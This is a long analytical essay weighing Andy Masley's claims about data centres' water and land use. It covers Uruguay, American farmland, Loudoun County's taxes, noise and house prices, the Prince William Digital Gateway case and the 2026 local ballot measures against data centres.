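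A dispute over a Google data centre in Uruguay was similar, except that this data centre would have used the public water supply. According to Hao's account, which Masley quotes, the sociology researcher Daniel Pena found Google's proposal on the environment ministry's website with the water figures marked confidential. The ministry refused to release them, so he sued under a constitutional clause on water and won in March 2023. The ministry then disclosed that the data centre would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use.

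During Uruguay's worst drought in 70 years, the authorities began adding brackish water from the Río de la Plata estuary to the public supply. Tap water in Montevideo turned salty, and thousands protested. Google's data centre was still a proposal, so it had not caused the shortage. In late 2023 Google changed the design to use waterless cooling and cut the planned size to a third of the original.

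Masley compares the project with Montevideo's water system, which supplies about 132 million gallons a day to 1.7 million people. He assumes that Google would have used only a fifth of the 2 million gallons a day, or 0.3% of the supply. The full amount would have been 1.5%. This comparison works better than the one for Santiago because it uses the right denominator. On either figure, the data centre would have been a small customer in a normal year. In a drought severe enough to put estuary water in the taps, the authorities might reasonably have refused even a small new customer, but the waterless design meant they did not have to decide.

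Pena's lawsuit was about secrecy, however, and the small percentage does not resolve that complaint. Until he won, only the ministry and Google had the figure needed to calculate the percentage.

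## American farmland: a small share of the land and a large change nearby

Masley estimates that by 2028 all American data centres and the ground around them will occupy about 1,400 square miles (3,600 square kilometres), roughly the area of Rhode Island. That equals 0.3% of the country's prime farmland, the Department of Agriculture's term for land whose soil suits crops well. The buildings would cover only about 25 square miles. Power plants could add up to 1,000 square miles, bringing the total to as much as 2,400, or 0.08% of the contiguous United States.

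He thinks the country has far too much farmland. Corn for ethanol, which the government makes oil refiners blend into motor fuel, takes up about 47,000 square miles. The government also pays landowners $1.85 billion a year to keep another 40,000 square miles idle. He adds that farmers who sell to data centres become rich, and that developers seldom want to build data centres where housing is short. He also says data centres employ so few people that a town need not build homes, shops and roads for newcomers.

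### Where the 1,400 square miles comes from

Nobody tracks the total area of data centre sites, and Masley calls his figure of 1,400 square miles (about 900,000 acres) a back-of-envelope estimate. He starts with about 300,000 acres for the roughly 4,000 existing data centres, which have a capacity of about 40 gigawatts (GW). He expects 85 GW by 2030 and allows 1,500–3,000 acres for each new gigawatt. He says this gives a total of 600,000 to 1,000,000 acres.

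His inputs give less than half that figure. Another 45 GW at those rates would need 67,500–135,000 acres, for a total of about 370,000–435,000 acres. He also uses 2030 capacity in an estimate for 2028. Correcting either mistake would strengthen his argument.

His allowance for each new gigawatt is generous too. Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite images to measure OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, at 875 acres, or about 730 acres per gigawatt if the site reaches its planned 1.2 GW. It found that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana covers 4.2 square miles, or about 2,700 acres. Masley gives 2,250 acres for the same campus, and AgWeb's *Land Rush* gives 3,650.

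Counting projects is another way to check the total. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, reports that more than 1,500 data centres are in development. The average site that developers bought in 2024 was 224 acres. The table adds 1,500 sites of that size to the existing 300,000 acres, then repeats the calculation with JLL's estimate of 500–800 acres for a modern AI data centre.

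| Method | Acres | Square miles | Equivalent share of prime farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masley's inputs, worked through | 370,000–435,000 | 570–680 | 0.12–0.15% |
| 1,500 new sites of 224 acres | 636,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Masley's published figure | 900,000 | 1,400 | 0.3% |
| 1,500 new sites of 500–800 acres | 1.05–1.5 million | 1,640–2,340 | 0.35–0.5% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, because developers will abandon some projects and not every new data centre is a giant campus. Even so, it is only half a percent.

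Masley's starting figure of 300,000 acres also looks reasonable. pv magazine's *Solar opportunity as datacenter electricity demand expected to triple in five years* (2025) reported that the land data company LandGate counted over 40,000 acres for data centres in Virginia and over 20,000 in Texas. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest American farm organisation, counts 4,925 data centres open or under construction, a quarter of them in those two states. If data centres in other states use the same amount of land on average, the national total is about 240,000 acres.

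Critics on the farm side don't claim a larger total than Masley's 900,000 acres. Gibbons (2026), in *Data Centers Aren’t the Only Threat to Farmland*, writes of "tens of thousands of acres" of lost agricultural land.

Estimates of the land needed to generate electricity are less certain. Masley's maximum of 2,400 square miles leaves out his own calculation that a fleet powered wholly by solar panels would need another 2,500–5,000 square miles. Including it raises the total to as much as 6,400 square miles, or 0.2% of the contiguous states. He says wind needs much less land than solar, but Gorey (2025), in *Data Drain*, cites a Texas study that found wind needs four times as much. The study probably counted the ground between the turbines, which farmers can still use.

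Solar power makes a much bigger difference to land use around a single campus. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At the output per acre that Masley uses, generating that much would take about 20,000 acres of solar panels, roughly ten times the area of the campus.

### Why developers want the same fields

According to *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture*, a paper by Higgins and Nelson for the Farm Bureau, farmland suits developers because it is usually clear, level and available in large unbroken tracts. Rural counties also rezone it for industry fairly easily. Developers want sites near high-voltage power lines and fibre-optic cables.

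Masley replies that most of the contiguous United States is within reach of high-voltage lines. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) also accounts for terrain, wetlands, flood zones and protected areas, and finds that the area suitable for the largest data centres is far smaller than the country. Farmers also want flat, well-drained ground, so the two industries compete for the same fields, while the national total includes mountains and swamps that suit neither industry well.

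The competition is moving to places with little experience of it. White and colleagues cite Pew's finding that 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas, and that 39% of all planned ones are in counties that have none today. Many of these places have volunteer mayors or part-time officials, who must negotiate with a large company's lawyers, engineers and financial analysts.

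Farm organisations disagree about how to respond to data centres. The Farm Bureau wants developers to use old industrial sites first where they can, but it supports data centres in general and defends landowners' right to sell. It also notes that farmers rely on data centres for the software that guides their planting and spraying. The Texas Farmers' Union has called for an immediate halt to construction, according to *The AI Data Center Boom Is Coming for Farmers* (2026), an article by the campaign group Food & Water Watch. Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, complained in Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (2026) that data centres face "no guardrails of any kind" and can take as much land as they want.

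### Three Texas projects and one tenant

Three large projects in Texas (Matador in the Panhandle, Pacifico in Pecos County and a Meta campus in El Paso) will use at least 16,000 acres, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Texas has about 126 million acres of farmland, and owners converted more than 1.8 million acres to other uses between 2017 and 2022. The projects' 16,000 acres equal about 0.9% of the converted farmland, or 16 days of conversion at that pace.

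The Texas A&M service that produced the 1.8 million figure does not report what the land became, so it is unclear how much went to houses, solar farms or other uses. The comparison also counts only three data centres, while companies plan at least 248 in Texas. At 224 acres each, those would take about 56,000 acres, or 3% of the 1.8 million, and at 500–800 acres each they would take 7–11%. Data centres would then be a minor but not negligible cause of farmland loss in Texas.

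Miller told the newspaper that companies are building on the state's "most valuable, most fertile farmland". That describes Pecos County and El Paso poorly, since they are mostly desert, but it is fairer for parts of the Panhandle and the plains around Haskell, a small town north of Abilene.

Cheyenne Buerger grows cotton, wheat and milo near Haskell, on rented land and on 6,000 acres that his family has farmed for over a century. His landlord sold 600 rented acres for a Google data centre. Buerger had a crop in the ground, and the landlord gave him 60 days to finish it and leave.

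Haskell County covers about 580,000 acres, so the 600 acres are 0.1% of it. Buerger's loss would be almost as hard to see in a county total as in the national one, yet he lost nearly a tenth of the land he worked. He got nothing from the sale, which made his landlord richer. He also reports that two years of construction traffic have damaged the roads he uses to move his equipment, and that lights shine through his window all night.

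Google has another project near Hereford, in the Panhandle. The first of four phases would cover 3,700 acres, about 0.4% of the county, and Google also wants land beyond the campus for a solar and wind farm. Chris Grotegut, a local rancher who went to the company's public meeting, guesses that the total will pass 180,000 acres, nearly a fifth of the county. Cattle could still graze much of that land if most of it is used for wind turbines.

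Grotegut is not worried. He was surprised to learn that Google plans to turn large areas into grassland to balance the project's water use with the supply. Farmers there depend on the Ogallala Aquifer, which is running dry because they pump it faster than it refills. Robert Mace, who directs a water research centre in Texas, told the Tribune that a new data centre is unlikely to dry up a neighbour's well, but that irrigation might last 25 years instead of 30. If so, the Panhandle could lose more irrigated farmland to falling groundwater than to the data centres themselves.

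### Food, incomes and places

The small national percentage is a good reason not to fear for the food supply. If all 900,000 acres had been growing corn at the 2024 average of 180 bushels an acre, the country would lose about 160 million bushels a year. Yields have been rising by about 1.9 bushels an acre each year. Across the roughly 75 million acres of corn that Masley's figures imply, that increase would make up the loss in about 14 months. Americans also export about a fifth of their food production by value and leave 30–40% of the food supply uneaten.

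The Farm Bureau worries more about the cumulative loss of farmland than about data centres alone, because several industries build on it. Farm Equipment's *Data Centers and Rural Land Destruction* cites an estimate by American Farmland Trust, a conservation group, that 2,000 acres a day are lost to all non-farm uses. That is 730,000 acres a year, or 0.08% of the country's 876 million acres of farmland, while corn yields grow by about 1% a year. Masley notes that farmland has shrunk by 69 million acres since 2000 and that farmers grew more food than ever on the rest.

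His ethanol comparison shows that the country has land to spare, but a data centre doesn't necessarily use that land. Developers buy whichever field is near a suitable power line, and it may grow vegetables. Even if it grows corn for ethanol, refiners must still buy 15 billion gallons of ethanol a year, so another farmer has a reason to grow the missing corn somewhere else. Building data centres doesn't end the ethanol mandate, though he is right that ending it would free far more land than blocking data centres would.

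The percentage of the nation's land that data centres use is not enough to predict what will happen to a particular place. It is also not enough to predict whether farmers will earn more or less, because that depends on who owns the fields.

### Owners, tenants and buyers

Landowners who sell to data centre developers can receive far more than farmland is usually worth. In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, 96 families sold 1,700 acres to developers for $586 million, AgWeb reports, which is about $345,000 an acre. Marilee and David Kiliti received $22 million for an 89-acre hog farm. By comparison, farm real estate is worth an average of $10,100 an acre in Iowa, $9,650 in Ohio and $9,250 in Illinois, according to farmdoc daily (2026), the University of Illinois's bulletin on farm economics.

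Masley finds it strange that people complain when an industry makes its neighbours' land more valuable. Most of a farming family's wealth is in its land, and the family can borrow against it or retire on it. He would rather see a new industry raise land prices than lower them. Some owners worry that higher land prices will raise their property taxes, but Indiana taxes farmland on what it can produce, at a base rate of $2,120 an acre in 2026, so a neighbour's sale should have little effect on tax bills there.

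This is a strong answer on behalf of owners. Masley accepts that higher prices hurt people who want to buy, but he calls it bizarre for a farmer to complain that his neighbours are now too rich to sell to him. The complaint is easier to understand from someone who is just starting to farm. At Ohio's average price, 100 acres cost just under $1 million. At the $60,000 an acre that developers offered Mervin Raudabaugh, a farmer in Pennsylvania, the same area would cost $6 million, which is more than a farmer could earn back from any crop.

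Higgins and Nelson argue that prices can rise even where developers have bought little, because speculation adds to the value of a field that a developer might want. They say this raises rents as well as purchase prices. Their argument is more convincing for purchase prices, because the rent a tenant can pay depends on what the crop earns, which speculation doesn't increase. Rents are more likely to rise where sales leave fewer acres to rent.

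Some farmers are already short of land to rent. A Farm Equipment columnist describes a Wisconsin dairy that wants to nearly double its herd with a new robotic milking building but is holding off because it doubts enough cropland will remain nearby to feed the cows. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, Talen Energy asked to rezone 800 acres that it owned and leased to farmers, who would have had to leave. The county commissioners unanimously refused. Tenants have no say in a sale, so a rezoning hearing may be their only chance to object.

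A data centre can also affect land prices over a much larger area than it covers, because the sellers may spend the proceeds on land elsewhere. Under section 1031 of the tax code, a farmer who sells land can put off the capital gains tax by buying other property of the same kind. If the Luzerne sellers had spent a tenth of their $586 million on farmland at Ohio's average price, they could have bought about 6,000 acres, three and a half times what they sold.

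This effect is hard to see across whole states. Illinois farmland lost 1–3% of its value in the first half of 2026, according to Pro Farmer's *Illinois Farmland Values Ease 1% to 3%* (2026), although developers are planning dozens of data centres there. Food & Water Watch says only 2.5% of American farmland is likely to come up for sale in the next five years, so newcomers already have little to bid on. That is still about 22 million acres, and the new sites implied by Masley's total would take less than 3% of it. Data centres do put pressure on buyers near particular projects, but there is little evidence that they are shutting young farmers out nationally.

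### Power lines and compulsory purchase

Masley defends land sales as voluntary deals that suit both the farmer and the company, and thinks outsiders should wish them well. Landowners may not have that choice with transmission lines, because a utility can often use eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public use in return for compensation. Masley calls this the one real land-use problem that data centres cause.

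Data centre companies cannot use eminent domain themselves, but the utilities that serve them can. AgWeb reports that utilities are taking homes and farmland for transmission corridors in two Pennsylvania counties and four in Georgia. Farming can usually continue under the wires, so much of the harm to owners is that they cannot refuse or hold out for the price a developer would pay.

Masley overlooks the difference in one case. When a news article said that a data centre in Wisconsin could cost residents their land, he commented that this only means they could be paid far more than it is worth "if they choose to accept the deal". But the resident in the article, 83-year-old Tom Uttech, was objecting to a utility's plan to run power lines about 300 feet tall across his 52 acres, which he could not refuse if the utility can use eminent domain.

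His wider defence is that the country must roughly double its high-voltage transmission by 2050 anyway to switch to clean energy, and that a line built for data centres can serve everyone on the grid. This is a fair argument for building lines but a weaker answer to a particular landowner, since the location of a new campus helps decide where the line goes and how soon it is built. Gorey also notes that the host community collects the tax revenue while the costs of the new infrastructure spread across the region.

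A data centre's need for water can also lead to compulsory purchase of land. Caroline County, Virginia, wants to take 11 riverside acres from the farmer Cory Garrett for a plant that would draw 14 million gallons a day from the Rappahannock River. About a third of that, 4.63 million gallons, would cool a data centre. Garrett says that losing the strip would disrupt irrigation across a 143-acre field with the best soil on his farm. The rest of the water is for other users, so the county might have wanted the land even without the data centre, though perhaps less of it or later.

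### What the money does not replace

Some owners turn the money down. Raudabaugh refused about $15 million and sold his development rights to a conservation trust for just under $2 million so that his 261 acres would stay farmland. In Mason County, Kentucky, Ida Huddleston and her daughter Delsia Bare rejected $26 million for 600 acres. Bare said the money "doesn't buy anything that you need". Part of the family's holding dates back to the Civil War.

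Masley answers Raudabaugh's fear that developers will cover "every square inch" by pointing out how much farmland is left. He is right about the quantity, but fields in another state don't help a family attached to one farm or to the view across a valley. In a February 2026 survey by White and colleagues, about 1,000 Americans rated their worry about farmland going to data centres at an average of 4.56 on a scale of 1 to 7, below their worry about water (4.77) and electricity costs (5.17). Rural residents worried more about farmland than others did. Sadie Darbro, writing for a University of Chicago sustainability forum, found that many rural people fear for their community's way of life.

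Data centres employ few people, which limits some of their effects on a town. Gorey gives an example from Virginia, where AOL's old headquarters employed 5,300 people at its peak and the three data centres replacing it will employ 100–150. A campus like that needs few new homes or schools, but the neighbours also get fewer jobs for the land they lose, and they must live through the construction first. In Holly Ridge, Louisiana, a town of fewer than 2,000 people beside Meta's Hyperion campus, CoStar News describes thousands of dump trucks and other construction vehicles where there used to be tractors and combines.

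The data centres proposed in Archbald, Pennsylvania, would take up about 2.4 of the town's 17 square miles, or 14%. Masley says that a share of that size isn't newsworthy on its own in a rural area with plenty of open land, and that a new college would change the town much more. The comparison weakens his argument, because residents would expect a say before a college took a seventh of their town. The proposed sites equal less than 0.2% of his national total.

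## Northern Virginia: data centres beside homes

Loudoun County, on the western edge of Washington's suburbs, has 213 data centres. That is more than any other American county, and about 14% of the national total, according to CoStar News' *Commercial properties gain traction near data centers, study finds* (2026). They occupy less than 3% of the county's land and supply 38% of its general fund, which pays for most public services. The loudest complaints come from people who live within a few hundred feet of the buildings.

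### What the 38% pays for

Both percentages come from a presentation by the head of the county's economic development department, Rizer (2025), *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*. Loudoun covers about 330,000 acres, so 3% is roughly 10,000 acres. The slides list 43 million square feet of data centres, which would cover about 1,000 acres if every building had a single storey. The 3% is therefore site area, and buildings cover at most about a tenth of it.

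The revenue is high because Virginia's counties tax computers every year as business property. Blue Ridge Leader, a local newspaper, reports that Loudoun charges $4.15 for each $100 of assessed equipment and $0.805 for each $100 of real estate. Servers assessed at $10 million bring in $415,000 a year, about as much as 74 houses worth $700,000 each, without adding pupils to the county's schools.

The *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) from Loudoun Coalition, a civic group, puts data centres' share of the county's local taxes at 45%. This is higher than their 38% share of the general fund, partly because that fund also includes other money, such as state aid, and partly because the 45% figure is for a later year. The new budget raises local funding for schools by $105 million and adds 234 county posts. The county plans to spend $4.25 billion on construction over six years, 41% of it on transport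 and 28% on schools, and will use surplus data centre taxes to borrow less for that work. Residents will also pay a lower tax rate on their cars.

Data centres provide 69% of this year's growth in local taxes. The Coalition's figures imply that those taxes are rising by nearly 9%, and that they would rise by less than 3% if data centres paid the same as last year. Spending by county departments has grown by an average of 10% a year since 2023, so a pause in construction would leave a budget gap even if no data centre closed. Computers also lose value quickly, and the tax on them falls too unless companies keep buying new ones.

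The county set up a stabilisation fund in 2023 to cushion any fall in this revenue. Its proposed 2026 budget would add $47.7 million, enough to fill the fund (Mary Scott Nabers, *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure*, 2025). The Coalition wants the county to slow its spending, pay down debt and rely on homeowners again for most of its revenue growth.

Virginia exempts data centre equipment from sales tax to attract the industry. The exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which investigates policy for the state legislature. Data centres have spread from the east of Loudoun County into the district of Laura TeKrony, a county supervisor. She told SWVA Today, in *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*, that the state should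 phase out the exemption.

### Loudoun's water

JLARC estimated that Virginia's data centres used 2.1 billion gallons of water in 2023, over a third of it reclaimed wastewater. That was less than 0.5% of the state's withdrawals, and one industrial plant used 17 times as much. Most data centre buildings used no more water than a large office building, which uses about 6.7 million gallons a year. Eleven used over 50 million gallons each, and the highest user used 243 million.

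The local shares varied far more, with data centres taking between 0.2% and 21% of the water, excluding reclaimed water, at the six utilities JLARC reviewed. JLARC judged the data centres' use sustainable for now, but it found that some planners approved projects without consulting the water utility about demand. Local officials were also unsure whether state law let them ask a developer for a water estimate, and JLARC recommended that legislators clarify the law.

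Loudoun Water, the county's main utility, began laying pipes for reclaimed water in 2010, largely to cool data centres. In 2025 it delivered more than 750 million gallons of reclaimed water to all its customers combined. The best available figure for potable water comes from a blog, Green Risks (2026), which reported on a talk about data centres. According to the blog, data centres used 952 million gallons of potable water for cooling, plus 90% of a reclaimed supply of 697 million gallons "per day". "Per day" must be a mistake for "per year", since the daily rate would add up to more than 100 times what JLARC found for the whole state.

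With that correction, Loudoun's data centres use about 1.6 billion gallons of water a year, or 4.3 million gallons a day, and 60% of it is potable. The potable part would meet the indoor needs of about 19,000 homes. Han and colleagues report a 2024 peak of 10.9 million gallons a day, so demand on the hottest day is at least two and a half times the average.

Data centres that use reclaimed water save drinking water but still reduce the flow of the Potomac River, because much of the water evaporates. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin makes this point in *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin*, which covers the basin's more than 290 data centre buildings. According to Green Risks, data centres account for 1–2% of the water drawn from the river on average. So far, that small share is a fairly good response to the complaint about water in Loudoun, which has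 a large river and has invested in reuse for years. It would be a weaker response in Botetourt County, in western Virginia, where Google may use 8 million gallons a day, which would require a new source.

### A hum below the legal limit

JLARC reviewed noise measurements from data centres that had prompted complaints and found levels of 40 to 59 decibels. Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties allow 55 or 60 decibels in residential areas, so the noise seldom breaks the law, but residents object that it never stops. Some told JLARC that they had migraines, slept badly, or had given up using their decks and gardens.

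Legal noise limits are better suited to loud parties than to data centres' cooling fans. Inspectors usually measure in A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low frequencies because people hear them less well, but a data centre's hum is mostly low-frequency. JLARC suggested adding a limit in C-weighted decibels, which count low frequencies more fully. It also noted that state law caps the fine for repeated noise violations at $500, which is trivial for a company that owns a data centre.

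Residents of Brook Haven, a neighbourhood in Loudoun, complained to the county in 2021, and the operator finished work intended to fix the problem in November 2023. Residents of Great Oak, in Prince William County, first called the police about noise in May 2022. By October 2024 Amazon, which owns the data centre, had reduced the noise but had not satisfied everyone.

JLARC found noise problems at about 15 sites, a tenth of those operating in Virginia. Over 60% of sites are more than 500 feet from land zoned for homes, but 29% are within 200 feet. JLARC expects more problems because developers are running out of better land and the buildings are getting taller. A typical site has 35 diesel generators and often a substation, and some sites need overhead power lines. Each building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, so neighbours of a large campus may live beside construction for seven years.

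Many data centres stand close to homes because zoning allowed them there "by right", so a developer who met the general rules needed no vote by elected officials. Loudoun originally classed data centres as offices. In Fairfax County, the rules required only a 40-foot setback for one site beside townhouses, though the developer planned a larger setback. Elected officials have also overruled their own staff to let Aligned Energy exceed the height limit near homes in Loudoun, and to rezone land in Prince William about 80 feet from a residential area and next to a school.

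Loudoun ended by-right approvals for data centres in March 2025, according to *Data Centers in Loudoun* by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group. The county is still working on new standards for noise and other effects.

### How much land is near 3% of a county

The county-wide percentage doesn't show how much land is near data centres, which depends on how the sites are arranged. If Loudoun's 10,000 acres of data centres formed one square block, about 1,000 acres outside it would lie within 500 feet of its edge. If the same 10,000 acres were split into a hundred equal square sites, well apart, about 11,400 acres would lie that close, though data centres would still take up 3% of the county.

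Loudoun falls somewhere between the two, with a dense cluster around Dulles Airport and newer sites farther west. The number of people a data centre disturbs also depends on what lies inside the 500-foot band, and may range from none beside a runway to hundreds beside townhouses.

Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a hum of 59 decibels at 200 feet would be about 41 at 1,600 feet. Noise from a long row of fans fades more slowly, and hills or other buildings also affect the level. A county average would still combine a few noisy gardens with thousands of quiet ones.

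A countywide percentage also understates the change in the areas being developed. JLARC calculated that Virginia's operating data centres cover an area equal to 1.4% of the farmland the state lost between 2017 and 2022. In Loudoun and Prince William, however, data centres accounted for 20–30% of all land development from 2013 to 2021. JLARC adds that builders would probably have put houses, shops or warehouses on some of that land instead.

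### House prices near data centres

Home prices in Fairfax, Loudoun and Prince William counties were higher near data centres, according to George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025), which studied 2023 sales. This was true of detached houses, townhouses and flats. The researchers, Terry Clower and Keith Waters, had expected homes near data centres to sell for less.

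The model had 13 factors, including whether a home was new and its distance from a Metro station and from industrial land. Davis reports that it explained 87% of the variation in prices in *Home Values and Proximity to Data Centers*, a column that a data centre developer helps to fund. Clower and Waters do not think buyers like data centres, but companies build them near good roads, jobs and reliable utilities, which attract buyers. Waters also suspects that many people don't know the buildings are there.

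Their companion study of substations shows that such a model may give very imprecise estimates for the nearest homes. *Residential Property Value Impacts of Proximity to Electric Substations* (Clower and Waters, 2025) used 10,727 sales in Fairfax County, of which only 12 were within 300 feet of a substation. Those 12 homes sold for about $34,000 more than the model predicted for similar homes farther away, with a standard error of $37,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $39,000 to a gain of about $108,000, so the study could not rule out a loss of 5% on an average home worth $711,000.

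Clower and Waters both warned against applying their data centre result everywhere. Clower told Davis that Northern Virginia has built too few homes for so long that pent-up demand might hide an effect on prices. Waters told Bisnow (*Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern*) that the effect might be larger where buyers have more choice, though he also thought the findings "probably more generalizable than people might imagine". When JLARC asked estate agents, assessors and opponents of data centres about home prices, almost none had seen them fall, and it heard the same explanation about scarce housing.

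In the Great Oak neighbourhood, prices fell by 7% in the year to June 2024 and rose by 18% the following year, but only seven homes sold in the first of those years. A reader commented under Davis's column that none of the 30 or so homes closest to the data centres had sold in three years. If that is right, the sales figures leave out the households with the most to lose.

Results from other studies differ. The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* describes national research in which the opening of a very large cloud or AI data centre cut nearby house prices by 6.8%, an effect that faded beyond about 14 kilometres. Other large data centres had little effect. Liu's 2026 Princeton thesis, *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, compared homes within 1.5 miles of data centres in Virginia and Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles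 away, and found an average effect close to zero. If the effect reaches 14 kilometres (about 9 miles), most of Liu's comparison homes would have lost value too, and the comparison would understate the loss.

An average can also hide opposite results at different sites. A consultancy hired by the developer Sabey found that homes near four Indiana data centres gained 42% in value between 2021 and 2026, against 41% in their wider markets. Bisnow looked at each site separately and found that homes near one had far outpaced their county, while those near the other three had lagged by 1%, 6% and 9%. The evidence does not support a general warning that data centres ruin property values, but it also does not show that the homes closest to them are safe from losses.

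### What the nearest households receive

Loudoun's tax revenue from data centres benefits residents wherever they live. A family 80 feet from a data centre pays the same property tax rate as one 15 miles away and uses the same schools and roads. The nearby family also lives with the noise, and because both families share the benefits equally, the revenue does not offset that disadvantage.

Lower property taxes offset very little of a loss in home value. If a $700,000 house lost 6.8%, the owner would lose $47,600 in value and save about $383 a year in property tax. An owner who could no longer sleep would get no tax reduction if the house kept its price.

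The county could afford to do more. Paying 1,000 households $47,600 each would cost $47.6 million, almost exactly what the 2026 budget proposed to add to the stabilisation fund. Supporters of data centres can fairly say that the gains are large enough to compensate the people who lose, but that doesn't help those people unless someone pays them. Quieter equipment would help more directly. JLARC advises counties to require sound modelling before construction, because reducing noise afterwards is difficult and expensive.

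JLARC found that a few local governments had rezoned land for homes in mainly industrial areas. People who buy a house beside an existing data centre have a weaker claim than those whose homes came first, because they may have paid less for the house.

### The Prince William Digital Gateway

A dispute over data centres in Prince William County, south of Loudoun, ended in court. The developers QTS and Compass Datacenters planned 22 million square feet of buildings on 2,100 acres along Pageland Lane, next to Manassas National Battlefield Park. The site covered about 1% of the county and would have held half as much floor space as all of Loudoun's data centres.

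Some of the project's first supporters were landowners and homeowners there who wanted to sell to developers. They approached members of the county board in late 2020, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Supporters also expected hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue. Opponents feared large buildings beside the battlefield, new substations and power lines, and heavy traffic through a rural area. Homeowners just outside the project's boundary would have lived with the view and the traffic without the chance to sell at developers' prices that owners inside it had.

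The board approved the project in two stages. In November 2022 it amended the comprehensive plan, a long-term guide that does not legally control what owners may build. In December 2023 it rezoned the land, which gave the developers the legal right to build data centres there. The Virginia Court of Appeals later voided the rezonings and left the plan amendment in place.

The case depended on whether the county had given the public notice the law requires before approving the rezonings. The court did not have to decide whether the campus was too large or too close to the battlefield, or whether the tax revenue justified it. Notice rules give neighbours a chance to object before a vote, which matters because a rezoning is often the last decision they can influence.

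In June, *Pageland Lane Suit Against QTS Developer Paused* (Potomac Local News, 2026) reported that an appeal was pending at the Virginia Supreme Court in a case named as the county board against the Oak Valley Homeowners Association. QTS withdrew its appeal the next month, ending the project, according to *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (Soisson, 2026).

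The county's plan still supports data centres along Pageland Lane, so another developer could apply, but the board would have to vote again on rezoning. The board has since become harder to persuade, and on 7 July 2026 it unanimously rejected a plan amendment for another campus of nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026). In September it also voted unanimously to end automatic approvals for data centres across the county (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

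## The votes of 2026: what opponents object to

The outcome for Prince William County's campus depended on a court ruling about public notice. On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of other places decided on data centres directly, in local ballot measures alongside the midterm elections for Congress. Nearly all of these places voted against the industry. The results show how strong the opposition is, but not why people voted as they did.

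### Forty of 41, or 42 of 42

Most news reports said that voters sided against data centres on 40 of 41 measures. The figure comes from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, and Bonatesta (2026) breaks it down in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects.

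*Data Center Constructions in the United States*, a University of Oslo paper (Miklian, 2026), reports that all 42 votes it counted went against data centres. It counts the same 13 defeats, but 29 restrictions instead of 27, and evidently leaves out Harwood. The omission is defensible because the paper includes only questions specifically about data centres, and Harwood's also covered other large developments. The abstract is less precise. It says that voters rejected 42 "data center proposals", but most of the 42 were restrictions that voters approved, and ten were advisory.

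Other counts differ. Fortune found 45 measures, with one vote in favour of data centres, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). McCauley counted 47 from the start of 2026 to 13 November, 46 of which went against data centres (*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

That total is already out of date. On 1 December voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city council had authorised the bonds in two ordinances in July, and residents then collected signatures to force a vote on each. The vote was about financing and tax arrangements for a project already under construction, so a defeat would not itself have banned it.

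| Source | Period | Measures | Against data centres | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonatesta | 3 November | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| Miklian | 3 November | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Fortune, in Political Wire | 3 November | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| McCauley | 2026 to 13 November | 47 | 46 | 1 |
| The same, plus Clarksville | 2026 to 1 December | 49 | 46 | 3 |

Two more votes were due in December, on a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, and on a ban on large data centres in Mandan, North Dakota.

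### Three of the measures

Grove City, Ohio, passed a measure that requires voters' approval for any project that would cover more than 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or take more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. These limits apply to each project, regardless of its share of any national total. A campus of 224 acres, the 2024 average, would need a vote whatever its cooling system. By Han and colleagues' planning figures, a 20 MW site with cooling towers would also need about 500,000 gallons on its peak day. A site that evaporates water only in summer would reach the power limit long before the water limit.

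Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, defeated four separate proposals to rezone residential land for industry, which would have allowed data centres there. Partly because Wilmington voted on four questions, Miklian's 42 questions went to only 39 electorates.

Harwood, a town of about 940 people, voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital is already building on 320 acres there. The mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that the requirements would burden other businesses and cost a small city too much. Mike Swartz, who supported the measure, said the speed of the Applied Digital project had "blindsided" residents. Supporters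 blame the defeat largely on a campaign against the measure, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Greenwood's headline overstates what the town chose, since a voter could dislike data centres and still think the review process too expensive.

### How far the results can be generalised

The places that voted were not a random sample of American towns. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), which usually start where some residents are already angry. Ohio alone held 21 of the votes, and the campaign group Conserve Ohio helped to draft many of those measures.

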